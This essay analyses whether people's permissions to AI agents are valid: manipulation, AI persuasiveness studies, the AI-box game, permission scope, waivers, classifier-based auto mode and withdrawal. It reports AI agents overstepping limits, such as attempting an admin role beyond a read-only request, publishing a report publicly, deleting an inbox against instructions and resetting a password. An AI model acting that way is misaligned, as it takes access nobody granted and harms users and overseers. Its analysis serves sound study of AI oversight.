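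Medical researchers disagree about how far recruiters may go to persuade people to join trials. Al and colleagues defended using framing and social norms to enrol more people, provided those people were not vulnerable. Merz (2023), in *A response to Al et al. Trials 2023;24:233*, called the idea an affront to voluntariness. The timing of a request may matter too. The protocol *Coerced consent in clinical research* describes an experiment that compares approaching patients on the day of their operation with approaching them earlier, and it treats timing as a possible influence that patients might not consciously notice.

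An agent that has read a person's mail can also tailor its persuasion to her. People judge influence aimed at one person more strictly than influence aimed at everybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on informed consent observes that many people accept smoking bans that partly work by making smokers feel ashamed, but would condemn a doctor who mocked one patient's smell to make him quit. Dana can allow for the encouraging stories she knows salesmen tell, but not for the agent's use of a weakness she doesn't know it has found.

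### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers usually place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion, but they don't agree on a definition. The main accounts differ on whether Dana's evening chat involved manipulation.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Dana knew that the agent wanted a yes, but not why it wrote at 5.40, so on this account it manipulated her. If the vendor had told her the reason for the timing, the timing would no longer count as manipulation. The definition fits guilt trips and nagging poorly, because people call them manipulative even though the target can hardly miss them.

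Other philosophers define manipulation as a kind of trickery that leaves the target with a faulty belief, emotion or pattern of attention. Robert Noggle gave an early version of this definition in 1996. On this view, the agent manipulated Dana if the owner was only mildly annoyed about the bill, because it made her more worried than she had reason to be. If he was about to dismiss her, her worry was reasonable and the agent did not trick her. Claudia Mills adds that a manipulator knows the reasons he offers are bad, which is hard to establish for an AI system.

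A third group treats manipulation as pressure short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who could refuse a drug but finds it awkward because his doctor has made it clear that he will be upset. Forty minutes of friendly argument puts some pressure on Dana, though less than the doctor puts on his patient. Noggle has since tried to cover both trickery and pressure by defining manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. One such mistake is acting against one's own better judgement, which Dana did if she approved to end the chat while still thinking she should refuse.

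Michael Klenk's account of manipulation suits software best. On his view, a manipulator uses whatever method works without caring whether it shows the other person good reasons, so manipulation doesn't require an intent to mislead. If a vendor keeps whichever messages most often get customers to say yes, whether or not they help customers decide well, Klenk's account would count those messages as manipulative even if every word was true. The likely objection is that much ordinary advertising would count too.

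Even a correct definition of manipulation would not settle whether Dana's permission is valid, because manipulation can sometimes lead a person to a decision that is her own. Kiener adapts a real case to show this. Betty has early cervical cancer that surgery would almost certainly cure, but she feels well and refuses to believe the diagnosis, partly because she is prejudiced against her black doctor. Kiener adds that she believes white men from her church are almost infallible, so the doctor asks a nurse who fits that description to tell her to take the evidence seriously. Betty looks at it, sees that she has been stubborn, and agrees to surgery because of what the evidence shows.

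The doctor has exploited a prejudice without Betty's knowledge, and she could not have resisted. Kiener nevertheless thinks her consent is valid, because the influence only got her to look at the facts. He concedes that her consent might be invalid if she had agreed simply because she thought the nurse wanted her to. For Dana, the question is whether the stories made her examine the savings and decide on them, or whether she approved because it was late and she dreaded the morning, and she may not know the answer herself.

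### How persuasive AI systems are

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text chat with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated the proposal again. The chats typically lasted 14 minutes, and people were not told whether their partner was human. The researchers compared each persuader's effect with that of a chatbot that discussed an unrelated topic.

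The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, among them four world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's ratings by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more. Later, 43 of the debaters had two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them, and still trailed it by 4.1 points.

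In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with an AI system or with a professional from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the professionals raised donations by an average of 6.6 pence a person, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

The AI systems seem to have won by supplying more information. They wrote almost 300 words per reply with hardly any delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The prompts had told the AI systems to argue by giving information, which had worked best in earlier research. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* describes that research, in which over 76,000 people talked to 19 models about more than 700 political issues.

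These experiments do not show whether people weighed a persuader's reasons or were impressed by how many there were. People responded to information, which seems to support the view that persuasion respects their judgement. But the number of checkable claims predicted a persuader's success better than the number of accurate ones did. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, far more than anyone can check in 15 minutes. People were also hardly more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of its claims were false.

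The experiments also did not test whether people would grant an AI system access to anything. The participants were paid volunteers who gave an opinion or part of a small bonus, whereas Dana would be risking the firm's records. About half of those who began by opposing a proposal still did not support it after talking to an AI system, while 48% did. And because some of the AI's claims were false, the results don't show how well a strictly truthful agent would do.

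The idea that an AI might persuade people to release it is much older than these systems. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, tried to answer people who said they would simply keep a dangerous AI shut inside a computer. He played the AI, and a volunteer who was sure he could not be persuaded played its gatekeeper. They typed to each other for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could refuse for any reason or none, and Yudkowsky could not offer him anything in the real world.

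The first two gatekeepers let the AI out. Yudkowsky later reported three more games for larger stakes, of which he won one and lost two. The players kept the conversations secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether he won with good reasons, emotional pressure or lies told in character. The games are weak evidence about real systems because there were only five, a human played the AI, and the gatekeepers had little to lose. The rules required the gatekeeper to let the AI out voluntarily, so tricking him into typing the words of release did not count. A gatekeeper who gave in to persuasion was therefore treated as having chosen freely, which is the point in dispute in Dana's case.

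### Four tests

If manipulated consent can be valid, it may help to ask about the granter's decision instead of the requester's methods. One possible test is whether Dana would still agree if she learned how the agent had influenced her. She might well withdraw on hearing why it wrote at 5.40, but perhaps only because she was angry that it had studied her mail, even though the savings had convinced her. Bromwich and Millum's objection to deal-breakers applies here too, because such a test lets later approval make valid a consent that was invalid when the person gave it.

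Another of Kiener's cases counts against the test. Alan publicly claims that people have a duty to volunteer for medical trials, but he has never joined one because he hates medical procedures. Carl, a researcher with a grudge, surprises him on live television and asks him to enrol. Alan knows exactly how Carl is influencing him and agrees anyway, but his consent still seems defective.

The same test fails when influence has shaped what a person wants. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew describes someone whose family punished her whenever she wanted anything for herself. She has grown up sincerely wanting to give things away, and on reflection she endorses that wish. Pettigrew thinks a visitor would still do some wrong by accepting an ornament she offers. He judges the case by how the preference formed and whether the process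 left her the freedom and resources to make up her own mind.

Pettigrew is writing about pressure from unjust societies and families, but a milder version could happen at work. Suppose the agent writes Dana's weekly reports, and for six months every report mentions the hours she lost to manual approvals. She comes to dislike approving things by hand. That view would be a good basis for consent if she had reached it by doing the work and watching the results, but it is a weaker one if everything she has read on the subject came from the agent.

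A second test is whether the person would still agree after a delay. It gives the right answer for Alan, who would probably have refused by the next morning, but the wrong one for the donors in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. When the researchers offered the donors another bonus about four and a half months later, the earlier chats had no detectable effect on how much they gave, yet few would conclude that the charity should return the first donations. The test can also miss persistent influence, because an agent that works in Dana's mailbox loses little by waiting overnight and resuming the conversation in the morning.

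A third possible test is whether the person had independent advice. In 2001 the House of Lords told banks how to protect wives who guarantee their husbands' business debts, mainly by making sure that a solicitor explains the risks to the wife in private. This is a sensible precaution, but it fails as a test of validity. Someone can validly consent without advice to a risk that she understands and is entitled to take, even if a cautious adviser might have talked her out of it. The adviser might also be no harder to persuade than she was. For example, a colleague who reads the same chat may find the same stories convincing.

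The last test is whether the granter could realistically have refused. Dana had already refused twice, which suggests that she could. Alan could have refused too, since Kiener stipulates that Carl's influence was easy to resist, so his consent passes the test even though it seems bad. The test also rules out Betty's consent, which seems good. And a conclusive reason can be harder to resist than a trick. A woman who learns that her house is on fire cannot realistically refuse to let the firefighters in, but nothing is wrong with her consent.

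Kiener proposes that a nudge undermines consent when the person responsible for it could not justify it to the person it influenced. Betty's doctor could say to her, "You would not look at the evidence, and I wanted you to see it before you decided." The vendor would have to tell Dana that it had chosen the moment when she was most worried about her job. This test fits the two cases better than the others do, but much depends on what counts as a justification, since the vendor would say that it saved the firm money.

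### When the persuader is also the adviser

In American contract law, persuasion can make an agreement voidable even without fraud or duress, under a doctrine called undue influence. Section 177 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* applies the doctrine when a person secures an agreement by unfairly persuading someone he dominates, or someone whose relationship with him justifies her in trusting him to look after her interests.

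A California court applied the idea in *Odorizzi v Bloomfield School District* (1966). Police had arrested Donald Odorizzi, a teacher, on a charge of homosexual activity. He had gone about forty hours without sleep when two school officials came to his flat. They said they had his interests at heart and that he must resign at once or face suspension and publicity. He resigned. The court found that his claims did not amount to fraud or duress, partly because the officials were entitled to begin dismissal proceedings, but it let him argue undue influence. It listed signs of excessive persuasion, such as an unusual time or place, a demand for an immediate decision, and the absence of any independent adviser.

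Dana's evening chat shows a few of those signs, but mildly. Her relationship of trust with the agent matters more. She would have discounted what a visiting salesman told her, but her firm had hired this agent to look after its storage. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan thinks that wrongful manipulation breaks the terms of the relationship between the two people. An assistant seems to do that when it uses what it learned from the firm's mail to win something for its own company.

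If the role was good for the firm, the vendor can answer that a loyal assistant should argue for it. That is a fair defense of the stories and the savings, but it does not explain why the agent needed to approach Dana when she was worried. Her permission is open to real challenge on this ground, though it is uncertain whether a court would treat software, or the vendor behind it, as a trusted adviser.

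### Can the gap in ability be too wide?

A more sweeping argument is that a permission's validity depends on how much better one party is at persuading than the other is at resisting. An adult could talk a six-year-old into swapping her bicycle for a balloon without saying anything false, and nobody would hold her to the swap. If AI systems become as far ahead of adults as adults are of children, the argument goes, no permission people give them will be valid.

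The usual reply is that this would void most agreements with experts, including a patient's consent to surgery she could not perform herself. The example of the child is also weaker than it looks, because the swap would be just as doubtful if another six-year-old had proposed it. The problem is therefore the child's immaturity, not the gap.

The defender can answer that a gap in knowledge differs from a gap in persuasive skill. A surgeon who knows more than his patient about arteries can tell her what she needs to know, but telling Dana that the agent is good at getting people to say yes does little to protect her. Good salesmen have the same skill, though, and the law generally holds their customers to what they sign. A lead of a few points over champion debaters is also much smaller than an adult's advantage over a small child. Even a huge gap would do no harm by itself. A brilliant speaker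 who persuades a reluctant neighbour to leave before a flood has not wronged the neighbour.

A narrower version of the argument concerns whether the person's answer still depends on the merits of the request. Moti Gorin holds that manipulators deliberately use influence that does not track reasons. Extending his idea, one could ask whether the agent would also have got Dana to approve a role that was bad for the firm. If it could have persuaded her to approve a bad role as easily as a good one, her approval no longer protects the firm. A vendor could measure this by having its agent argue for harmful requests that it never carries out, much as Anthropic planted a dangerous command among its testers' prompts. This criterion also has a counterexample. Gabriel, who stopped reading the consent form, would probably have signed whatever Dr Chang recommended, but Bromwich and Millum accept his signature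 because he had chosen to rely on her.

Something may be wrong with the evening chat even if the permission stands. Rees and Ichikawa argue in *The limits of consent* that people can wrong each other through an imbalance of power even when there is consent. On that view, Dana's firm could complain about how the vendor treated her, and could reasonably stop doing business with it, without claiming that the vendor's agent lacked permission when it deleted the files overnight.

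## How far does a permission reach, and how long does it last?

Even if Dana's permission meets every condition for valid consent, the vendor can still wrong the firm by going beyond what she allowed, as Anna Mohr's surgeon did. People consent to an act under a description, so a valid permission covers only acts that fit that description.

Dana wanted a smaller storage bill, and the vendor told her in a short message that the agent could move, compress and delete files. The vendor didn't mention whether the agent could move them to another company's servers, or read the contracts to decide which ones mattered. Whether the agent stays within her permission depends on how we fill gaps like these.

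### Three ways of fixing the limits

The simplest rule is that the agent may do only what the message or the role lists. Both sides can check its actions against the record afterwards, but no list is complete. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, give the example of a self-driving car that has to find the most efficient route, which might mean the fastest, the shortest or the one without tolls. Read literally, Dana's words forbid the agent to make a temporary copy of a file before compressing it, because they don't mention copying. They also let the agent delete every file the firm has, which would cut the bill to almost nothing.

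If Dana's permission covers only what she intended, it doesn't cover emptying the account. This also fits Dougherty's view that people waive only the rights they intend to waive. But the vendor can't see her intentions. If she meant to allow changes only to photographs and never said so, the vendor would exceed her permission by compressing a spreadsheet and have no way of knowing it. Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy*. In their formal model of consent for software agents, consent requires an outward act as well as an inward one, and only another outward act can change or revoke it. Otherwise a granter could silently change her mind and then accuse someone of breaking the new terms.

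The third rule is agency law's test for actual authority, which Dana failed in the version where she ignored the owner's instruction. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an agent has actual authority if he reasonably believes, when he acts, that his principal, the person he acts for, wants him to do so. Desai and Riedl imagine a boss who tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. The boss never mentioned FedEx and might have preferred to save the money, but the assistant probably had authority because a reasonable person with the same information could have thought that speed mattered more than price. He almost certainly would not have had authority to charter a plane. Desai and Riedl also mention an AI agent that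 is told to order the ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake and buys a ticket to Japan.

The agency rule seems to suit AI agents best, because it treats the words and the likely intention as evidence, and the test is only what an assistant could have worked out. It needs some adjustment, because a human agent lacks authority if he did not believe he had it, and nobody knows how to settle what a language model believes. A court or an unhappy customer can instead ask what a reasonable human assistant would have concluded from the same information. That standard will often be strict, since an AI agent may have read a great deal. If it has read in the firm's mail that the tax office has asked for the 2019 invoices, for example, no careful assistant in its position would take "clear out old files" to include them.

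Human agents also owe a duty of loyalty, which means putting the principal's interests ahead of their own. Desai and Riedl oppose treating software as a legal agent, but they think developers should train AI systems to respect this duty. The duty could help settle the limits of a permission. If two readings are plausible and the wider one earns the vendor more, the duty is a reason to choose the narrower one.

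The rule binds the granter too. An employer who gives an agent wide discretion must accept the agent's reasonable choices, even ones she later regrets. If Dana tells the agent to halve the bill however it likes, she can't fairly complain that old files now take longer to open.

### Billing roles, passwords and customer records

Permission to pursue a goal does not cover every means of reaching it. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that when someone at the company asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and an automated check blocked it. The role would have worked, because an administrator can also read the bills. But it went far beyond the words of the request, and nobody could reasonably have thought the person wanted it.

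The wording of the permission is less helpful in another incident Anthropic describes. After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. If the instruction was simply to share the report, publishing it was one way to comply, but a sensible assistant would have inferred from the choice of an internal drive that the report was for colleagues.

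When the granter has stated a limit, no rule is needed to infer one. The News International's *Meta AI breach* describes how an agent running on OpenClaw, a program for building personal AI assistants, began deleting the Gmail inbox of Summer Yue, Meta's head of AI safety and alignment, although she had told it to ask for confirmation before acting. The agent exceeded her permission under all three rules.

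A harder case involves Hatch, Meta's internal name for a consumer agent that books restaurants, shops and manages mailboxes. The Information's *Inside Meta's Efforts* describes the company's extensive work to make Hatch safe before release. Kumari's *How AI agent risks are moving from developer sandboxes to consumers* relays a report that Hatch, after accessing Gmail, changed the password of a Meta employee's account on a health-tracking website without the employee's consent.

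Many websites reset a password by emailing a link to the customer, so anyone who can read the mailbox can take over other accounts, even if they were given permission only for "email". The permission to access Gmail did not, as worded, allow Hatch to change anything on the health site. The employee's intention would be less clear if, say, the employee had asked Hatch to fetch some sleep data and Hatch had no password for the site, because resetting it would have been a way to finish the job. Even then, a sensible assistant would have asked first, because a question takes a minute and a new password can lock people out of their own accounts.

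Meta has reportedly added a separate store for password-reset links and login codes, and what it calls a "hard gate", which makes Hatch stop for approval before sensitive actions. These measures set limits in advance, so less depends on how the agent interprets what the user wants. The reports describe tests among Meta's own staff and do not show how often Hatch went wrong.

An agent can exceed a permission just by reading a message. *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026) reports that Meta's Muse agent reminded an employee, on her personal phone, to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Suppose she had let Muse read her notifications so that it could manage her calendar. Many people choose Signal to keep companies from reading their messages, so her choice of app was evidence that she would not want Muse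 to read hers, even though the reminder did no obvious harm and some users would welcome it.

Sometimes an agent has permission for each step but not for the combination. ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* describes an agent that a firm has separately authorised to read its customer records and to write to its marketing platform. When the agent copies customers' details from one system to the other, it puts them to a use that nobody approved. The wording of the permissions doesn't rule this out, but the reasons for granting them might. A human assistant who may read the records to answer complaints, and may use the marketing platform to schedule posts, has no reason to think that his employer wants to send advertisements to people who complained. The customers may also have objections, which the firm cannot waive for them.

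The number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of permissions. Ten permissions make 45 possible pairs, so a person who has carefully considered ten requests may not have considered any of the pairs. Asking about every pair would bring back approval fatigue. Maurice Sikkink of the software company Stormly told ITPro that a pop-up for every intermediate step would make agents almost pointless. He wants agents to stay within a clearly defined boundary and leave a record that connects each result to the user's original request.

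### What limits can users set?

A granter can state her limits only if the system gives her a way to do so. Michael and Roesner sorted 21 proposed permission systems partly by how each one gets the user's rules. Some offer a short menu like those on phones, with choices such as "Always", "Once" and "Never". Six let users write their rules in ordinary language, and one lets them write a program. Five don't ask for rules and instead infer them from the user's request or its context.

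The researchers found three aims in these designs. Twelve systems try to spare the user effort, eleven express the rules in a formal language, and twelve enforce them without relying on an AI model's judgement. No system fully achieves all three, and none comes with a proof that its enforcement works correctly. These aims conflict. Dana would find it easiest to write "don't touch anything the tax office might want", but a model would probably have to interpret that sentence and might get it wrong. A formal rule that protects one folder is dependable, but it doesn't cover an invoice saved elsewhere.

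The five commercial products tended towards extremes. In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT asked for approval of every action that its permission settings covered, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. Codex had an automatic reviewer, off by default, but the setting applied to every tool in the session, so a user could not let the reviewer handle her calendar and keep decisions about email for herself. Michael and Roesner could not inspect the products' internal workings, and the details may already be out of date because companies change the products often.

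### Giving up the right to be asked

When Dana clicks "Always allow", she permits future actions and gives up the chance to consider each one. Bioethicists call this a waiver. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of people who donate blood for one medical study and, under American rules in force since 2018, may authorise its use in later studies that nobody has designed yet. Another example is a patient who finds the list of options tedious and asks her doctors to choose.

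Defenders of such waivers say that informed consent is a right and not a duty, so a patient may decline to use it. Bioethicists are usually much less happy with carte blanche, or consent to whatever the doctor thinks appropriate. According to the entry, the easiest waivers to accept are "waiveable waivers", in which the patient hands over decisions but can take them back at any time. The entry also suggests that some rights may be impossible to give up, such as the right not to be in a trial that one cannot leave.

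A standing permission to compress files fits this pattern well. Dana knows what kind of act she is allowing and can switch the permission off. Turning off all prompts is closer to carte blanche. That broader permission may still be valid if the agent works on a spare computer with nothing important on it, because she then knows roughly the worst that can happen.

Many people have chosen not to be asked for permission each time. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either run it in a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for Bash, the program the agent uses to run typed commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. The 62% combines users who silenced prompts for one kind of command with users who silenced all of them, so it does not measure how many gave blanket permission. Claude Code's users are also mostly programmers, and Anthropic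 published the figures to argue for replacing the prompts.

Anthropic's data show that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some Bash commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any command, while a further 43% had rules that allowed anything written in a particular programming language, such as Python. Because a Python program can delete files, send mail or do almost anything else, Anthropic considers the two kinds of rule practically equivalent.

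Whether such a rule is a valid waiver depends on what its writer thought it allowed. A programmer who knew that allowing "Python" meant allowing nearly everything is like Vincent, who agreed to any medical needle. One who thought she was allowing a few harmless test scripts has probably permitted only those, although the software will run other Python code too.

*Let the Agent Do It?* warns designers against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because the user may be approving out of fatigue. But two of the proposals in Michael and Roesner's survey adjust their rules based on what the user allows or refuses, and give her no way to prevent or reverse the change. A person who approves ten requests to compress a folder has agreed to those ten compressions, but not to stop being asked.

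*Let the Agent Do It?* reports an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that participants wrote in advance blocked less overreach than approving each action or having a model review the actions. A person had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions. People are apparently poor at foreseeing what they will want to forbid, which is a reason to keep standing permissions narrow.

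### Is automated approval consent?

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, checks the agent's proposed actions. It is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending a user's secrets to outsiders, so a user who wants to take one of them has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

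The classifier's approval is not the user's consent, and the classifier comes from the company that sells the agent. Similarly, having a second surgeon check every operation might save lives, but his approval would not be the patient's consent. Consent depends on the user's own decision about the classifier. If she turned auto mode on and knew roughly what it does, she gave standing permission for actions that pass the check, much like a patient who lets her medical team settle routine matters. The classifier then helps keep the agent within that permission.

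Many users did not turn auto mode on themselves. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026, with a notice in the product, and announced in October that most of its other apps would follow. Users could choose a different setting, so the default works like an organ donation policy that counts everyone as a donor unless they object. Defenders of the default can say that most users would agree if asked, and that opting out is easy. This argument is fairly good when the classifier stops an action that the user would otherwise have approved by reflex. It is weaker when the classifier allows an action that used to trigger a prompt, because the user may have been relying on that prompt.

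Sometimes a permission setting suggests that users will decide for themselves when an AI reviewer might decide for them. The Claude chatbot created an email draft under the setting "Needs approval", which Michael and Roesner attribute to an AI reviewer. The setting gave users no hint of this possibility.

Anthropic's best argument is that the classifier protects people better than their own clicks do, as it did with the paid testers. When the company used a model to grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, it found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. People who use auto mode may do different work, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference. Better protection also doesn't show that users agreed to it, just as managing someone's savings well doesn't show that she agreed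 to have a guardian.

Other researchers try to predict the user's own answer. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people which data an AI assistant should share in imaginary situations. They then built a system that learned from each person's earlier decisions and from those of similar people. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, and 94.4% among its high-confidence predictions. Without the person's own history, its accuracy fell to 66.9%.

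A prediction that someone would agree is evidence about her wishes, but it isn't agreement. Doctors rely on presumed consent when a patient is unconscious, but a user at her desk can answer for herself. The Encyclopedia entry describes a hypothetical patient who refuses a treatment even though a highly reliable algorithm predicts she would be glad to have had it. The law and many people's moral views still favour respecting her refusal. Predictions can also be wrong, and at 85.1% accuracy, about one decision in seven goes against what the person would have chosen. Wu and colleagues also found that their participants often permitted too much or too little, and a system that learns from those decisions may repeat their mistakes.

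Someone who knows all this could still reasonably let a predictor make small decisions that she can reverse. Its approvals would then fall under her standing permission. If she never made that choice and the system has no record of her decisions, it is relying on what other people allowed, and they had no right to give permission for her.

### Withdrawal, expiry and upgrades

A patient may stop a treatment she has agreed to many times, and under agency law the principal may end an agent's authority. Until someone withdraws it, consent can last a long time. Apeiron and colleagues give the example of a parent who lets a child borrow the car and then goes to sleep. The consent still holds, although the parent is no longer thinking about it.

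Software can make it hard to withdraw a permission. Summer Yue could not use her phone to stop the agent and had to run to the computer where it was working. When Michael and Roesner gave Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, access to a folder, they found no way to revoke that access within the product. New sessions started without it, but an old session kept it when the user returned. As far as they could tell, the only permanent fixes were changing the computer's own settings, if it had suitable ones, or removing the app. Only six of the 21 proposed systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission, and two of those six allow it only between sessions. The commercial products were generally better at this than the proposals.

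A standing permission that the granter can't withdraw is hard to justify as a waiver. It resembles a clinical trial that the participant can't leave, and most people who click "Allow" don't know they are giving a permission they can't take back.

A login token, the temporary credential that lets an agent into a system, may work for hours after the firm has withdrawn its permission. Harry Varatharasan of the identity-checking company ComplyCube told ITPro that in such cases the agent may be genuine and harmless but its authority is "stale". The vendor should stop the agent as soon as it hears from Dana, because a working token doesn't extend her permission.

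Withdrawing permission affects only what the agent does afterwards. If the agent validly deleted duplicates on Monday, Dana's withdrawal on Tuesday doesn't make that deletion wrongful. Withdrawal is harder to apply to half-finished jobs. A surgeon, for example, can't simply stop partway through an operation. Similarly, an agent halfway through moving the firm's invoices should leave them complete and readable in one place, and then do nothing more.

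Permissions can also end without anyone withdrawing them. In Apeiron and colleagues' model, a consent can have an expiry condition, and it normally includes the requester's goal. A man who borrows a friend's car to move house can't keep it after he has moved. On that reasoning, the wider role lapsed when the agent finished removing duplicates, unless Dana wanted the agent to tidy the account every month. The cloud company's control panel will list the role as active until somebody removes it, so the vendor should either ask Dana about it or give it up.

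Upgrades raise a related problem. Apeiron and colleagues tie each consent to a particular agent, action, goal and set of norms, and treat a change in any of these as a new consent. If a new version of the software counted as a new agent, Dana would have to renew her permission after every update. But if "the agent" meant the vendor, the company could replace the model with a far more capable one without telling her.

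The test for disclosing risks in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* suggests a middle course. The vendor would have to ask again if a reasonable person in Dana's position would attach significance to the change. She would not care about a corrected spelling mistake, but she probably would care if the model could now write and run its own programs, because that makes its power to delete files riskier. She would also care if the vendor stopped requiring its agent to check with her before deleting files.

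A change made far from the user can also matter. Google offered businesses a setting that kept data about their visitors from its advertising service. ITPro reports that after Google switched it off, the share of American websites that ignored visitors' opt-outs rose from 81% to 87%. The timing does not prove that Google's change caused the rise, but visitors who had opted out had little way of knowing about the change.

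### Mistakes and defective permissions

American law lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with automated programs. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under Section 10, an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent may avoid the error's effect if the program gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct it. She must notify the other party promptly when she learns of the error, take reasonable steps to return anything she received, and not have benefited from what she received. The parties cannot contract out of this protection.

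Suppose Dana means to approve the deletion of a folder called "Archive 2011", taps "Archive 2021" by mistake, and the vendor's agent deletes it at once. Section 10 might let her cancel the approval, though that would not bring back the files. If the agent had asked her to confirm the name, she would probably have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which is less favorable to her. The Act therefore gives vendors a reason to add a confirmation step, but it doesn't require the step to be one that tired people notice.

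The rule also protects only "an individual", and it is uncertain whether that includes an employee acting for a firm. It covers only errors that a person makes with another party's program. Desai and Riedl cite a newspaper columnist whose ChatGPT agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs. Because his own program made the purchase, section 10 would probably not help him against the shop.

The requester is often the one who discovers a problem. Suppose the agent, while sorting files, finds the owner's instruction that nobody may give outsiders the power to delete records. There seems to be no settled rule about what an AI agent should do next, but the duties of human agents suggest an answer. According to Desai and Riedl, human agents must act only within their authority and must pass on information they gain while doing the work.

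By analogy, the agent should stop deleting files, but it may go on compressing them if Dana was clearly entitled to allow that. It should also make sure the owner hears about the problem. Telling only Dana might not be enough, because the problem could embarrass her, and telling only the vendor would inform the company that profits from the role. Telling the owner matters even if the permission is only voidable and so stands until the firm cancels it, because the firm can't decide whether to cancel it without knowing about the defect.

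The agent should be slow to repair the damage itself. Restoring deleted files or erasing copies it made would again use access it may not have, and could destroy evidence the firm needs. It would do better to list what it has done, say which steps it can reverse, and wait for an answer.

One objection is that anybody could then disable the agent by planting a document that declares its permission invalid. That is a reason for the agent to check the claim with the owner through a channel the firm already uses, and waiting for an answer usually does little harm. When waiting would do a lot of harm, as when the agent is holding off an attack on the firm's computers, its position is much like that of a doctor with an unconscious patient. It should do only what is needed to prevent serious harm until it can reach someone entitled to decide.

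## Does valid consent make an AI system's gain in access or power legitimate?

In the simplest version of the cloud case, the vendor tells Dana the truth, she understands it, she is entitled to decide, and nobody pressures her. The agent stays within the wider role and cuts the bill by a third, so the firm has no complaint. But Dana gave permission only on behalf of her firm, and the vendor now has power that could affect other people too.

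Philosophers who write about legitimacy ask what gives someone the right to hold power over others. Using the power well doesn't give them that right. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, imagine a person with an excellent investment record whose friend spends impulsively. She would manage his money better than he does, but that doesn't entitle her to manage it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) makes the same point about AI systems, which can be useful without being authorised. The friend could give the investor the right to manage his money by asking her to take over, and Dana's valid permission seems to do the same for the vendor.

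### Costs that fall on other people

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, doubts that consent can make power legitimate in general. He is writing about companies that govern people's digital lives, and considers the defence that their users accepted the terms. One of his objections is that a user's acceptance also affects people who accepted nothing, since a company can use one person's data to draw conclusions about others. Users, he writes, "lack authority to sign others up to suffer the costs".

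Dana's approval also affects people outside her firm. An attacker who hijacked the agent could delete the warranty records that the firm's customers rely on, and nobody asked the customers whether they would accept that risk. Lazar concludes that such effects make it doubtful whether consent works at all, which seems too strong. Someone who lends a neighbour her car also puts other drivers at risk without asking them. Traffic law, licensing and insurance limit the risks that drivers may impose on one another, and her consent operates within those limits. It lets the neighbour take the car but doesn't excuse him for speeding. Similarly, Dana's approval releases the vendor from a duty to her firm, but the vendor needs some other justification for the risk to the customers.

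Other people's safety can also limit a refusal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on informed consent says that doctors may not perform a substantial intervention on a competent adult without consent, except where third parties are in severe jeopardy. A vendor might appeal to that exception if Dana refused to let its agent close a security hole that criminals were using to attack other firms.

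Stone and Mittelstadt think the stakes matter as well. They study automated decision systems, which make or inform decisions such as who gets a loan, a school place or bail. In their view, consent can at best legitimate the low-risk ones. Many people don't know that such a system is judging them, and few would understand how it works. Many also can't avoid it. A defendant can't choose a court that doesn't use risk-scoring software, and the nearest school without automated admissions may be too far away. Poorer people have fewer alternatives, so they are the most likely to be judged by systems they haven't validly consented to.

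The argument about understanding has less force for grants to AI agents, because a granter, like a surgical patient, need not know the technical details. The argument about alternatives is stronger, but a cancer patient can validly consent to chemotherapy even when the stakes are high and he has no good alternative. He is deciding about a risk to himself, though, and his consent has to justify only the treatment, not the hospital's position as the only one in the region.

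Dana's firm could have chosen another vendor, so her permission passes this test too. The case would be different if the firm let the agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, because the vendor would then have influence over people who may never have heard of it. Stone and Mittelstadt think a new power relation like this needs its own justification, even if the firm was already entitled to make the decision itself. Dana's consent can't justify it, because the agent judges the customers, not her.

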